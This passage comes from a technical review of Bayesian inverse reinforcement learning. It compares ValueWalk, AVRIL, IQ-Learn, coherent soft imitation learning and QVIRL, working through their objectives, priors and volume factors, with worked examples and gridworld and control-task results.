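To support this, they measured how well each method predicted the demonstrators' actions on the 100 held-out trajectories. With more training trajectories, ValueWalk's log likelihood rose and its predictions became less uncertain (their entropy fell), as should happen with a Bayesian method. AVRIL's log likelihood rose consistently only on Lunar Lander, and its entropy tended to increase with more data.

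On Lunar Lander, AVRIL's average log likelihood started at about −10, far worse than the −1.39 from guessing at random among the four actions. This means AVRIL was badly overconfident, but most of its predictions may still have been good. If nine predictions in ten were nearly perfect and the tenth had a log likelihood of −100, the average would also be −10.

Network size might also explain part of ValueWalk's advantage, since smaller networks often overfit less on a handful of trajectories. The baselines had two hidden layers of 64 units, or between 4,600 and 5,000 weights by the same count as in the table, while ValueWalk had at most 916. Bajgar and colleagues tried AVRIL with networks of ValueWalk's size, and it did about as well or worse, which makes this explanation less likely for AVRIL. They report no such check for behavioural cloning or EDM.

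ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train on a single Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, while AVRIL took between 1 and 5 minutes. Some of the runs with fewer trajectories used a CPU instead. ValueWalk used 10,000 sampling steps for Lunar Lander and 5,000 for each of the other two tasks. The paper lists 4,000 warm-up steps for Lunar Lander in the main text but 2,000 in the appendix. The full set of 75 runs would take between six days and two months on one card, which may be why the experiments used only five splits. Once trained, the apprentice chooses each action in under a millisecond.

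### What the scores show about rewards

The control tests are good evidence that ValueWalk can imitate a demonstrator from few examples. They are much weaker evidence that its reward samples are right. The held-out log likelihood and the entropy would be exactly the same if every sampled Q-function had a wrong constant added in each state, because such constants cancel from the likelihood. The rewards would be completely different. The game scores are almost as insensitive. (Taking the median of each action's Q-values can make the constants matter when the samples disagree about the best action, but this says nothing about whether the constants are right.)

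A sampler that ignored rewards might do as well as ValueWalk. One could test this by running HMC on the weights of a behavioural-cloning network, with a normal prior over the weights and no inverse Bellman operator. If it matched ValueWalk's scores, the advantage would come from averaging over many networks, not from the reward prior. The 2024 paper doesn't include this comparison. In Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 experiments, all the methods tested, including behavioural cloning, reached expert level on Lunar Lander with 15 trajectories, so high scores there don't require a good reward posterior.

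The true rewards in these environments are public. CartPole, for instance, gives a reward of 1 at every step until the pole falls. Bajgar and colleagues do not compare the sampled rewards with them, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret anyway, because many rewards explain the same behaviour and the demonstrators were not Boltzmann agents with α = 3.

The more useful comparison is with exact samples from the posterior, but none exist for these tasks. PolicyWalk cannot handle continuous states, and Bajgar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no scalable Bayesian reference available for Lunar Lander. They argue that MCMC is valuable despite the computing time because, given enough compute, it "produces samples from the true posterior" that can be used to check faster methods. Algorithm 1 already serves this purpose in gridworlds, but Algorithm 2 cannot yet do so in continuous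 environments, and its output is described as an approximate posterior.

Two checks would take little compute compared with the control experiments. One is to run Algorithm 2 with a small network on the 3×3 board and compare its reward samples with Algorithm 1's. The other is to run Algorithm 2 on CartPole without demonstrations, where the sampled rewards at the evaluation points should look like draws from the Gaussian process. If the weights drift or the rewards bunch around zero, a likely cause is the missing volume factor or the missing weight prior.

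## Inverse soft-Q learning and its Bayesian readings

Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn; Garg et al., 2021) trains one Q-function by gradient descent and uses the inverse Bellman operator to compute one reward function from it, whereas ValueWalk uses the operator to sample from a posterior over rewards. IQ-Learn's training objective nevertheless closely resembles the logarithm of a posterior density, which raises the question of how far it is from a Bayesian method.

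### From rewards and policies to one Q-function

IQ-Learn starts from maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the demonstrator highly and every other policy poorly:

max_R min_π  E_D[R] − E_π[R] − H(π) − ψ(R)

E_D averages over the demonstrator's steps and E_π over the policy's steps, both with later steps discounted. H(π) is the policy's entropy and ψ is a penalty on the reward. The obvious procedure adjusts R in an outer loop and solves a reinforcement-learning problem in an inner loop. Adversarial methods alternate small updates to the reward and the policy instead, which is faster but often unstable.

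Garg and colleagues change variables. For a fixed policy π, the soft inverse Bellman operator is

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), with V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

In matrix form this is R = Q − γP^π(Q − log π), where P^π is built from π in the same way as ValueWalk's P̄. With π fixed, the map from Q to R is also one-to-one, so the search can run over Q-functions and policies instead of rewards and policies.

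Now the inner problem needs no search. For a given Q, its solution is the Boltzmann policy π_Q with α = 1, and V^π becomes the log-sum-exp of the Q-values. The policy's average reward plus its entropy is (1 − γ) times the value of the starting state s₀. With a squared penalty on the reward, only a maximisation over Q remains:

J(Q) = E_D[R] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − E_D[R²] / (4α_reg)

A larger α_reg means a weaker penalty, but the paper also prints the penalty as αr², where a larger α means a stronger one. Anyone reimplementing it should check which form is meant. When actions are continuous, a second network approximates the Boltzmann policy. After training, the reward for a recorded or simulated step is Q(s,a) − γV(s′), and averaging over next states gives R(s,a).

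IQ-Learn performs well at imitation. Trained on one demonstration of a simulated humanoid robot, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for the adversarial method GAIL.

### A likelihood with a penalty

The first two terms of J simplify because of a telescoping sum:

E_D[V(s) − γV(s′)] = (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

Along a trajectory, each later state's value appears once with a plus sign and once, from the step before, with a minus sign. The discounting makes the two cancel, and only the starting state's value survives. Replacing the second term of J with the left-hand side leaves, on each step,

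[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − [V(s) − γV(s′)] = Q(s,a) − V(s) = log π_Q(a|s)

In the two-state world with reliable moves, γ = 0.9 and the usual Q-values, the soft values are V(A) = 10.31 and V(B) = 12.02. For a step from A to B, the implied reward is 10 − 0.9 × 12.02 = −0.82, and V(A) − 0.9V(B) is −0.50. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.31, the logarithm of the 73.1% probability of moving.

The whole objective is then

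J(Q) = the mean over recorded steps of [log π_Q(a|s) − R² / (4α_reg)]

Garg and colleagues use this form when the learner has only recorded demonstrations, and Kang points out that its first part is the mean log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. Offline IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning with a penalty on the implied rewards. The transitions enter only through this penalty. When Garg and colleagues removed them on CartPole by setting γ to zero, which leaves a penalty on the Q-values themselves, training became unstable and the scores decayed.

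The simplification does not carry over to the online version, where the learner can act in the environment. There, the average of V(s) − γV(s′) runs over a mixture of the demonstrator's and the learner's steps, so the terms no longer cancel step by step. Including the learner's steps helps in states that the recorded demonstrations miss. In a test with one such state, which the learner reached half the time, behavioural cloning scored 54 out of 100 and online IQ-Learn scored 100. The Bayesian reading below applies to the offline version.

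### Reading the penalty as a prior

Multiplying J by the number of recorded steps and taking the exponential gives the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations times one factor exp(−R²/(4α_reg)) per step. Up to a constant, each factor is a normal density with mean zero and variance 2α_reg. Maximising J therefore finds the peak of a function that resembles a posterior over Q-functions, with a Gaussian prior on the rewards but no determinant. This function is nearly the density that ValueWalk's Algorithm 2 samples, except that IQ-Learn uses the soft maximum and treats the rewards at different steps as independent.

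In most offline runs, Garg and colleagues gave the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01, which corresponds to a demonstrator with α = 100. This weight multiplies the log-likelihood in J by 0.01 and reduces the implied variance of the rewards to 0.02α_reg. With α_reg = 1, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.14. This is still a loose constraint, because at α = 100 a reward difference of 0.14 changes the odds between two actions by a factor of more than a million.

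But the Gaussian factor isn't a prior, because each new demonstration adds another copy of it. If the demonstrator takes the same action in the same state m times, the variance for that reward shrinks to 2α_reg/m. A prior enters Bayes' rule only once, so enough data outweigh it, whereas this penalty grows with the likelihood and keeps the same relative weight.

Suppose a demonstrator with α = 1 chooses repeatedly between two actions that both end the episode, so each Q-value is just a reward. The true rewards differ by 1, so the demonstrator picks the better action 73.1% of the time. After 1,000 choices, a standard normal prior on each reward, counted once, gives a most probable gap of 1.00. IQ-Learn with α_reg = 1/2, which also corresponds to a standard normal density, gives a gap of 0.52 and predicts that the demonstrator picks the better action 62.8% of the time, and it would give the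 same results after a million choices.

The reason lies in the condition for the maximum, which for this penalty is

R(s,a) = 2α_reg × (1 − ρ_π(s,a) / ρ_D(s,a))

where ρ_π and ρ_D are the discounted frequencies with which the learned policy and the demonstrator take action a in state s. A policy that matched the demonstrator exactly would need a reward of zero everywhere, and with zero rewards the policy would be random. IQ-Learn settles in between. A weaker penalty moves it closer to the demonstrator: with a variance of 100, the gap in the example is 0.99. The settings used in the experiments probably caused little bias of this kind.

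J doesn't penalize the reward of an action that the demonstrator never takes in a visited state. Lowering that action's Q-value raises the likelihood, and J levels off as the Q-value goes to minus infinity. The exponential of J then has an infinite integral over Q-tables, so it can't be normalized into a probability density, and J may have no maximum. A neural network hides this problem because its outputs for different actions are linked and training stops after finitely many steps.

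Garg and colleagues also consider penalties that are zero inside a permitted set of rewards and infinite outside it. Counting such a penalty more than once doesn't change it, so it behaves like a real prior, uniform over the permitted set. Limiting each reward to a fixed range gives the uniform prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggested. In practice, Garg and colleagues limit the Q-values instead, which is a much looser constraint. With rewards limited to ±1/2, four actions and γ = 0.99, the Q-values can reach ±189, and two such Q-values can imply a reward of several hundred.

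### The most probable reward and the most probable Q-function

Even with a genuine prior that is counted once and covers every state-action pair, the location of a peak would depend on the choice of variables, because the Jacobian determinant can make the density over Q-functions and the density over rewards peak in different places.

In the two-state world with no demonstrations and standard normal priors, the most probable reward function is zero everywhere. The soft determinant is largest when the agent moves often, which shifts the peak of the Q-density towards Q-functions that assign moving a higher value. The most probable Q-function implies rewards of about −0.19 for staying and +0.19 for moving, although the prior is the same for both actions.

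Omitting the determinant distorts a sampler, but it is correct when searching for the most probable reward. The product of likelihood and reward prior depends only on the reward function, so its maximum is the same whether the search runs over rewards or over the corresponding Q-functions. IQ-Learn with a proper prior would therefore return the Q-function of the most probable reward. Adding the determinant would instead give the most probable Q-function. Neither estimate measures how much probability lies elsewhere.

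### Which reward IQ-Learn returns

Adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the penalty alone determines which of the rewards that explain the behaviour is selected. Kang describes this selection as a preference built into the penalty, not as identification of the true reward. When the penalty is weak, IQ-Learn selects the compatible reward with the smallest mean squared value over the steps the demonstrator takes.

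For the two-state demonstrator from the anchor-action example, again with reliable moves and γ = 0.9, the calculation gives the following rewards if the demonstrator starts in A.

| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the demonstrator's discounted steps | 4% | 11% | 83% | 2% |
| Reward from IQ-Learn, weak penalty | −1.15 | −0.41 | 0.17 | −3.57 |
| Posterior mean, standard normal prior | 0.01 | −0.71 | 1.49 | −0.79 |

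Both rewards reproduce the behaviour exactly. IQ-Learn assigns a reward of −3.57 to moving from B because the demonstrator rarely does it, so a large negative value there is penalised only slightly. The demonstrator's habits have therefore affected the weighting of the rewards, which they should do through the likelihood, not a prior. A demonstrator with the same choice probabilities that started in B would lead to a different reward.

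Garg and colleagues report that their recovered rewards have a correlation with the true ones of 0.99 on CartPole and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but 0.67 on the Atari game Pong. The Hopper comparison used the total reward per episode, which is insensitive to errors in the state values. If V is wrong by c(s), the error in a step's reward is c(s) − γc(s′), and these errors nearly cancel when summed over an episode. At γ = 0.99, each state between the first and the last contributes only 1% of its c to the total. A high correlation of totals is therefore good evidence that the reward ranks whole episodes correctly, but weak evidence about the reward of any single step. Garg and colleagues also warn that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in another environment.

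Kang's recommended estimator keeps the likelihood but replaces the penalty on all the rewards with the squared Bellman error for the anchor action alone. With unlimited data, minimizing this loss gives the true Q-function in every state the demonstrator visits. A second network learns the expected next value, and the loss subtracts the difference to remove the excess that a single recorded next state causes in Algorithm 2. The method still returns a single Q-function, whose accuracy is limited by that of the anchor.

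### Ensembles of IQ-Learn

A simple way to estimate uncertainty with a method that gives only point estimates is to train it several times and measure the spread of the results. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) included an ensemble of IQ-Learn models to test whether this alone would match their own Bayesian method, Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL). On Lunar Lander and a simulated motorway, they report that QVIRL reached expert-like scores with fewer demonstrations than the baselines and varied less between runs. With few demonstrations, the baselines also overfitted, giving low probability to held-out expert actions, but they all caught up when given more.

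This suggests that ensembling was not enough when data were scarce, but Bajgar and colleagues show the ensemble's results only as curves alongside the other methods. They did not include the ensemble in the gridworld experiments, where they could have compared its spread directly with ValueWalk's samples to see whether it resembles the reward posterior.

An ensemble trained with inverse soft-Q learning may not sample the reward posterior. Its members usually differ in their initial weights and the order in which they see the data. Garg and colleagues proved that the objective has a single solution if the data include every state-action pair. In that case, members that store Q-values in a table would all converge to the same solution, and their spread would be zero. With neural networks, the spread comes from the initial weights and incomplete training. The members are then samples from the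 distribution of training outcomes, which the user's beliefs about the reward influence only through the penalty.

Training each ensemble member on a resampled set of demonstrations would be more principled. The spread across members would then approximate the estimator's sampling error, which is close to the posterior spread for the gaps between Q-values when data are plentiful. However, every member would still choose its state values with the same penalty, so the spread in those values would shrink towards zero as the number of demonstrations grows. But under an independent Gaussian prior with four actions per state, an average of a quarter of the reward variance should remain.

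One remedy would be to draw a random reward function from the prior for each ensemble member and penalise the distance from that function instead of from zero. The resulting state values are exact posterior draws if the demonstrations have already fixed the gaps between action values, the penalty weights every state-action pair equally, and the prior is an independent Gaussian. With scarce data, the draws would only be approximate.

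Treating ensemble members as posterior samples is easier to justify in ordinary reinforcement learning than in IQ-Learn. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) treats each member as a particle in an approximate posterior over Q* and the transition probabilities. The agent in that setting observes rewards, so each step gives evidence about both the level of the Q-values and the gaps between them. An IQ-Learn ensemble lacks this evidence because it is trained without observed rewards.

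### Coherent soft imitation learning

A different Bayesian reading starts from the policy. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, begin with the update that soft reinforcement learning uses to improve a policy:

q(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) × exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ)

Here p is a starting policy, usually uniform, and λ is the weight of the entropy bonus, or 1/α. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with p as the prior and the exponential in place of a likelihood. Watson and colleagues call q a pseudo-posterior because the exponential is not the probability of any data.

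They then invert the formula. If q is already known from behavioural cloning, taking logarithms gives the Q-function, and the inverse Bellman operator then gives the reward. This is the formula of Cao and colleagues with log(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) in place of log π(a|s), and V can again be chosen freely. Watson and colleagues drop the V terms and call the remaining term, λ log(q(a|s)/p(a|s)), the coherent reward. For the demonstrator in the table and a uniform p, it is −0.62 for staying in A, 0.38 for moving from A, 0.68 for staying in B and −3.33 for moving from B. The reward is positive for actions the demonstrator favours and negative for the rest. It should be zero in states far from the demonstrations, so that the agent gains by returning to states near them.

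That last property requires q to fall back to p wherever there are no data. This is easy with a table, but ordinary neural networks extrapolate and tend to give extreme actions. Watson and colleagues approximate a Gaussian process with a network whose final layer is wide and periodic, and put a prior on that layer's weights. The cloning step maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations minus a penalty for moving the distribution of weights away from this prior.

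Reinforcement learning with the coherent reward then refines the cloned policy. The cloned policy is already optimal for that reward at the same λ, so further training at that λ would not improve it. Lowering λ makes the agent follow the reward more closely, which helps when the demonstrations cover only part of the environment.

The method has a distribution over weights and a distribution over actions in each state, but instead of sampling rewards, it averages over the weights to get one policy q, which gives one reward. Drawing separate weights would produce a distribution of policies, with a coherent reward for each. V would be zero in every draw, so the resulting reward distribution would leave out the uncertainty that demonstrations cannot remove. The weight prior also describes beliefs about how the agent acts, so a user could not use it to specify that most rewards are near zero.

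Watson and colleagues say they do not seek the true reward, and their method, coherent imitation, imitates well. They compared it with IQ-Learn on small boards with known transitions, training without wind and testing with wind that pushed the agent off course. On a board with one goal and one forbidden square, the demonstrator scored 0.052 in the wind, coherent imitation scored 0.044, and IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning both scored 0.002. Their equal scores fit the view of IQ-Learn as penalised cloning, although IQ-Learn outscored cloning by 0.244 to 0.200 on a board with several goals and no wind.

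### A sampler over soft Q-functions

An arXiv search found no work that runs a sampler over soft Q-functions with an explicit reward prior, though the search may have missed some. The closest matches concern ordinary reinforcement learning. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) samples a posterior over Q* with MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples through a series of gradually sharper distributions. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) places a prior on the parameters of the Q-function and uses the posterior to choose which policy to try next. In both, the agent observes its rewards, so the Bellman equation helps form the likelihood, whereas in IRL the rewards are unobserved and the equation turns the reward prior into a prior on Q-functions.

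The missing sampler would need little new theory. Its log density is

Σ log π_Q(a|s) + log p_R(R) + log det(I − γP^π)

with the sum over recorded steps, R from the soft inverse operator and P^π from the Boltzmann policy. Compared with the offline IQ-Learn objective, the reward prior counts once, covers every state-action pair and comes with its determinant. The log-sum-exp also avoids the problems that the softmax-weighted average causes in ValueWalk. On a gridworld, the sampler would differ from Algorithm 1 by only a few lines. The samples would describe the soft demonstrator, so they would not match PolicyWalk's, and checking them would require a version of PolicyWalk that plans with the soft Bellman equation.

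## Variational posteriors over optimal Q-values

A sampler represents the reward posterior as a list of draws, which took ValueWalk hours to produce in continuous environments. Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL) uses a formula instead. It assumes that the optimal Q-values follow a multivariate normal distribution, uses gradient descent to find the mean and covariance that best fit the prior and the demonstrations, and calculates a distribution over rewards from them. Bajgar and colleagues presented QVIRL at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026.

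### A normal distribution over Q-values

On a gridworld, QVIRL can store the means and the covariance matrix directly. In larger environments, a neural network takes a state-action pair and outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, a short vector (four numbers in most of the experiments). The correlation between two Q-values depends on the distance between their embeddings, using the same bell-shaped formula that ValueWalk's Gaussian-process prior applies to states. The Q-values of any finite list of state-action pairs therefore have a joint normal distribution.

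The correlations matter because demonstrations do not determine the overall level of the Q-values. In the two-state world with reliable moves and γ = 0.9, the state values had a posterior standard deviation of about 5 and a correlation of about 0.99. If a Q-value and the value of the next state have the same standard deviation and correlation, the reward Q − 0.9V has a standard deviation of 0.84. Ignoring the correlation would give 6.7, about eight times too large.

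### The largest of several uncertain Q-values

The inverse Bellman operator needs the maximum of the next state's Q-values, and the maximum of several normal variables is not itself normal. Bajgar and colleagues approximate it with formulas from Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*. For two normal variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance c, let

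ω² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c and ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω

The mean and the mean square of the larger variable are then

E[max] = μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν)

E[max²] = (μ₁² + σ₁²)Φ(ν) + (μ₂² + σ₂²)Φ(−ν) + (μ₁ + μ₂)ωφ(ν)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(ν) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below ν.

Suppose that in state A the Q-values for staying and moving have means 9 and 10, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Then ω = 1 and ν = −1, so Φ(ν) = 0.159, Φ(−ν) = 0.841 and φ(ν) = 0.242. The maximum has a mean of 9 × 0.159 + 10 × 0.841 + 0.242 = 10.08 and a standard deviation of 0.95. The mean exceeds 10 because staying is sometimes the better action.

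These two moments are exact. With more actions, QVIRL treats the maximum of the first two Q-values as normal, takes the maximum of that and the third, and so on, introducing some error at each step. The same recursion gives the covariance between the maximum and any other variable in the model, as if the state value were a weighted average of the Q-values, with weights of 0.159 and 0.841 in the example. Bajgar and colleagues note that chip designers use a similar construction to propagate uncertain signal delays through a circuit.

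A simpler option, max-mean, assumes the action with the highest mean is certainly the best. In the example it gives a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, which is close. When both means are 10, Clark's formulas give 10.40 and max-mean still gives 10, so at γ = 0.9 max-mean overestimates the reward of any step into A by 0.36. This error grows in proportion to the uncertainty. On a 3×3 board, Bajgar and colleagues found a visible error in only two squares, both leading to states where the best action was uncertain. They advise anyone reimplementing QVIRL to start with max-mean and add Clark's formulas once it works.

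### How the volume factor enters

With either approximation, each reward is a linear combination of normal variables and so has a normal distribution. The mean reward is the mean Q-value minus γ times the expected mean of the next state's value.

Max-mean on a small board shows what has happened to the Jacobian determinant. The greedy policy of the mean Q-values is fixed, so all the rewards come from one matrix multiplication, R = BQ, where B = I − γP̄ is the matrix from ValueWalk. If the Q-values have covariance Σ_Q, the rewards have covariance

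Σ_R = B Σ_Q Bᵀ, and therefore det Σ_R = (det B)² det Σ_Q

QVIRL compares this reward distribution with the user's prior using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. When both distributions are normal, this divergence contains the term −½ log det Σ_R, which equals −log det B − ½ log det Σ_Q. The loss therefore includes the same log determinant that ValueWalk adds to its log density, but the programmer doesn't have to write it explicitly.

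In the two-state world, det B is 0.01 if the agent stays in both states and 0.19 if it moves from both. For the same Σ_Q, this term adds 4.61 to the loss in the first case and 1.66 in the second. The difference of 2.94 is the log of the ratio of the determinants, 19. An implementation that computed the divergence over Q-values with p_R(BQ) as the prior density on Q would omit this term and favour staying, as a sampler without the determinant does.

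With Clark's formulas, the rows of B contain the weights (0.159 and 0.841 above) instead of a single greedy action, and QVIRL adds a little variance to each reward to account for uncertainty about which action is best. The exact reward distribution would be a mixture with a different determinant for each possible policy. QVIRL replaces this mixture with one normal distribution, so it handles the volume factor exactly only when the policy is certain.

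When rewards depend only on the state, QVIRL fits a distribution over state values, as ValueWalk does, and I − γT replaces B.

### The approximate likelihood

The probability of a recorded action is now an average of the Boltzmann formula over all the Q-values that the model considers possible. This integral has no known closed form. Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, who developed it to measure the confidence of image classifiers without training many networks:

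p(a|s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp(−α(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + 3α²v_ab/π²))

Here μ_a is the mean Q-value of action a, and v_ab is the variance of the gap between the Q-values of a and b. Uncertainty about a gap shrinks it in the formula, so the predicted choice probabilities move closer to equal. When the variances are zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann probabilities.

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) presents the derivation in two steps. The first writes the Boltzmann probability in terms of pairwise comparisons between actions and averages each comparison separately. The second replaces each average with a standard formula for two options. Bajgar and colleagues checked the approximation against 10,000 random draws and found it reasonably good, but they used only two actions. The first step is exact in that case, so their check covered only the second.

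The first step can be much less accurate. Suppose α = 1 and there are three actions. Two have known Q-values of 0 and 3, and the third has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The demonstrator should pick the third action about 38% of the time, but the formula gives 27%. It treats exceeding 0 and exceeding 3 as separate requirements, although any Q-value above 3 is also above 0. The three probabilities also add up to 0.93. Lu and colleagues rescale them to sum to one, but Bajgar and colleagues' equation does not include this step. Rescaling would raise the 27% only to 29%.

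### Averaging before taking the logarithm

Variational inference usually minimises the KL divergence from the approximation q to the true posterior. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the objective for a reward posterior with Bayes' rule. Up to a constant, the divergence is

KL(q‖prior) − E_q[log p(D|R)]

The second term averages the log-likelihood over rewards. QVIRL's loss has the same first term, but it averages the probability of each recorded action before taking the logarithm. Bajgar and colleagues call their objective "similar to" the standard one and do not discuss the difference.

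The order has a large effect when the demonstrator visits the same state many times. In the earlier example, the demonstrator chooses between two actions that both end the episode, with α = 1, rewards that differ by 1 and a standard normal prior on each reward. The table compares the exact posterior for the gap between the rewards with the distribution that minimizes QVIRL's loss, calculated from the formulas above. Each entry gives a mean and a standard deviation.

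| Recorded choices | Exact posterior | Minimum of QVIRL's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ± 1.41 | 0 ± 1.41 |
| One, the better action | 0.73 ± 1.21 | 0.61 ± 1.37 |
| 1,000, of which 731 the better action | 1.00 ± 0.07 | 1.21 ± 1.24 |

After a thousand choices the exact posterior is narrow, but QVIRL's distribution is almost as wide as the prior, and a million choices would not narrow it further. A wide distribution centred on a gap of 1.21 gives the better action a probability of 73.1%, the same as a distribution concentrated at a gap of 1. The two distributions fit the observed choices equally well, but the wide one has the lower loss because it is closer to the prior.

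QVIRL should therefore be close to the exact posterior when demonstrations are scarce, and overstate the uncertainty when they are plentiful. The standard loss would avoid this overstatement, and the average in it could be estimated from random draws of the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tried training with random draws in place of the approximate likelihood, though without extensive tuning. Training was slower and unstable, and the apprentices performed worse.

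### Mini-batches and the weight λ

On a gridworld, the loss weighs one divergence, calculated over all the rewards at once, against every recorded action. In a continuous environment, QVIRL calculates the divergence on small batches of transitions. Each batch contains some of the demonstrator's steps and, if possible, auxiliary steps from elsewhere, such as test runs of the current apprentice. Without auxiliary steps, the reward distribution gets no training in places the demonstrator never visited, which is where a user most needs its uncertainty to be accurate.

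B is no longer square. A batch of 64 Lunar Lander transitions involves 64 rewards and up to 320 Q-values, one for each step taken and four for each next state. Unlike ValueWalk's Algorithm 2, QVIRL is not missing a volume factor, because it starts with a distribution over Q-values and derives the distribution of any list of rewards from it. The covariance of those rewards is BΣ_QBᵀ whether or not B is square. QVIRL also needs no prior over the weights, because it looks for a single best set of them.

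The balance between prior and evidence suffers in QVIRL. The method divides the batch's divergence by the number of points in the batch, multiplies it by a coefficient λ, and sets it against the log probabilities of the batch's recorded actions. Bayes' rule would determine the balance, but only if one knew how many independent rewards the environment contains, and that number has no clear meaning in a continuous environment. Bajgar and colleagues regret having to introduce λ, and they do not include its value in their list of training settings.

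With a fixed λ and a fixed batch size, the prior has the same relative weight whether the user has one trajectory or fifteen. The same is true of IQ-Learn's penalty. To restore the Bayesian balance, λ would have to be inversely proportional to the number of recorded steps.

On Lunar Lander and Highway (a driving simulator), the prior also changed during training. Bajgar and colleagues started with a Gaussian process that had a mean of −1, a standard deviation of 50 on Lunar Lander and 1 on Highway, and lengthscales calculated from the demonstrations. Gradient descent then adjusted the standard deviation and lengthscales together with the network, which can reduce the loss by moving the prior towards the posterior. Fitting these parameters to the data is common in regression, where the user only wants good predictions. In Bayesian IRL, the prior determines the relative probability of rewards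 that fit the behaviour equally well, so the user would want to know the final values, which Bajgar and colleagues do not report.

### The test on 100 gridworlds

The main evidence that QVIRL approximates the reward posterior comes from 100 random 8×8 gridworlds. The agent could stay or step in four directions, and 10% of the time a random action replaced the intended one. Each square's reward was drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and, judging by the reported densities, a standard deviation of 3. The prior was the same distribution. Some squares ended the episode, including the 10% with the highest rewards. For each gridworld, the learner saw five demonstrations of at most five steps, generated with α = 2. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL with 5,000 ValueWalk samples.

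They gave AVRIL an advantage by letting it use the transition probabilities, which the original version does not, and by choosing its constraint weight on ten held-out boards to bring it as close as possible to ValueWalk. That weight is hard to choose. On a 3×3 board, a weight of 0.1 essentially returned the prior, 0.2 gave reward distributions that were far too narrow in five of the nine squares, and 0.5 collapsed nearly all the distributions to a point.

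| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distributions | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted actions | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Return in the worst 10% of cases, risk-averse policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

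The Wasserstein distance in the first row is how far, on average, you would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. QVIRL's distance of 0.486 is about a sixth of the prior's standard deviation, and AVRIL's is more than half.

The coverage of 90.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the true rewards came from the prior, the prior's own 90% intervals would also contain them about 90% of the time, without any demonstrations. The demonstrations added little information: the prior alone would have an average log density of −2.52, and both methods improved on this by less than 0.1. This is unsurprising with at most 25 recorded steps on 64 squares. The coverage does show that QVIRL avoids AVRIL's overconfidence, but the distance in the first row is better evidence that it learned what ValueWalk learned.

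The fourth row measures the share of probability that each method and the reference assign to different actions, which averages about 21% for QVIRL and 25% for AVRIL. QVIRL's reward distributions are much better than AVRIL's, but its predictions of what the demonstrator would do are only slightly closer to the reference. The approximate likelihood and the order of averaging are both plausible causes, and comparing the three methods on boards with only two actions would help to separate their effects.

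The last two rows give scores for the apprentice policies that each method produced. A score of 0 is the return of a random policy under the true reward, and 100 is the best possible return. When the apprentices maximised the mean reward, QVIRL's came close to ValueWalk's, while AVRIL's did worse than a random policy.

The risk-averse policies maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst tenth of the reward functions in the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues scored all the policies under ValueWalk's posterior. Switching to the risk-averse goal raised QVIRL's score only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered its true return from 70.8 to 66.9. ValueWalk's risk-averse apprentice scored 62.1, and its true return did not fall.

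The shape of the distribution may explain some of this. On the 3×3 board, many of the exact reward distributions had a long tail towards low rewards. A normal distribution is symmetric, so even with the right mean and variance it assigns too little probability to the very bad outcomes that matter most to a risk-averse planner. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using a warped distribution that can represent skew. The posterior over state values was closer to normal on the 3×3 board, and QVIRL fitted it better than it fitted the reward posterior.

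The spread is still useful to a user in a smaller example, a board where only one square's reward was unknown. The apprentice could reach the goal through that square or go around it. Under the mean reward, going through was worth 8.0 and going around 5.2. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations from the mean reward, the value of going through fell to 2.7, so the apprentice would go around.

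### Did the reference sampler include the determinant?

All these comparisons treat ValueWalk as the true posterior, but Bajgar and colleagues do not say in their 2026 paper whether the reference runs included the determinant, which they had judged unnecessary in 2024. They promise to publish the code on GitHub, but searches have not found a public repository.

QVIRL's loss includes the volume factor automatically. If the reference runs left it out, the two methods were approximating different posteriors, and some of the distance of 0.486 would be due to error in the reference. An agent on these boards could stay in a rewarding square instead of ending the episode, so omitting the factor could distort the reference as it did in the three-square corridor. QVIRL's coverage does not fall short as ValueWalk's does, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

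### Lunar Lander, Highway and Atari

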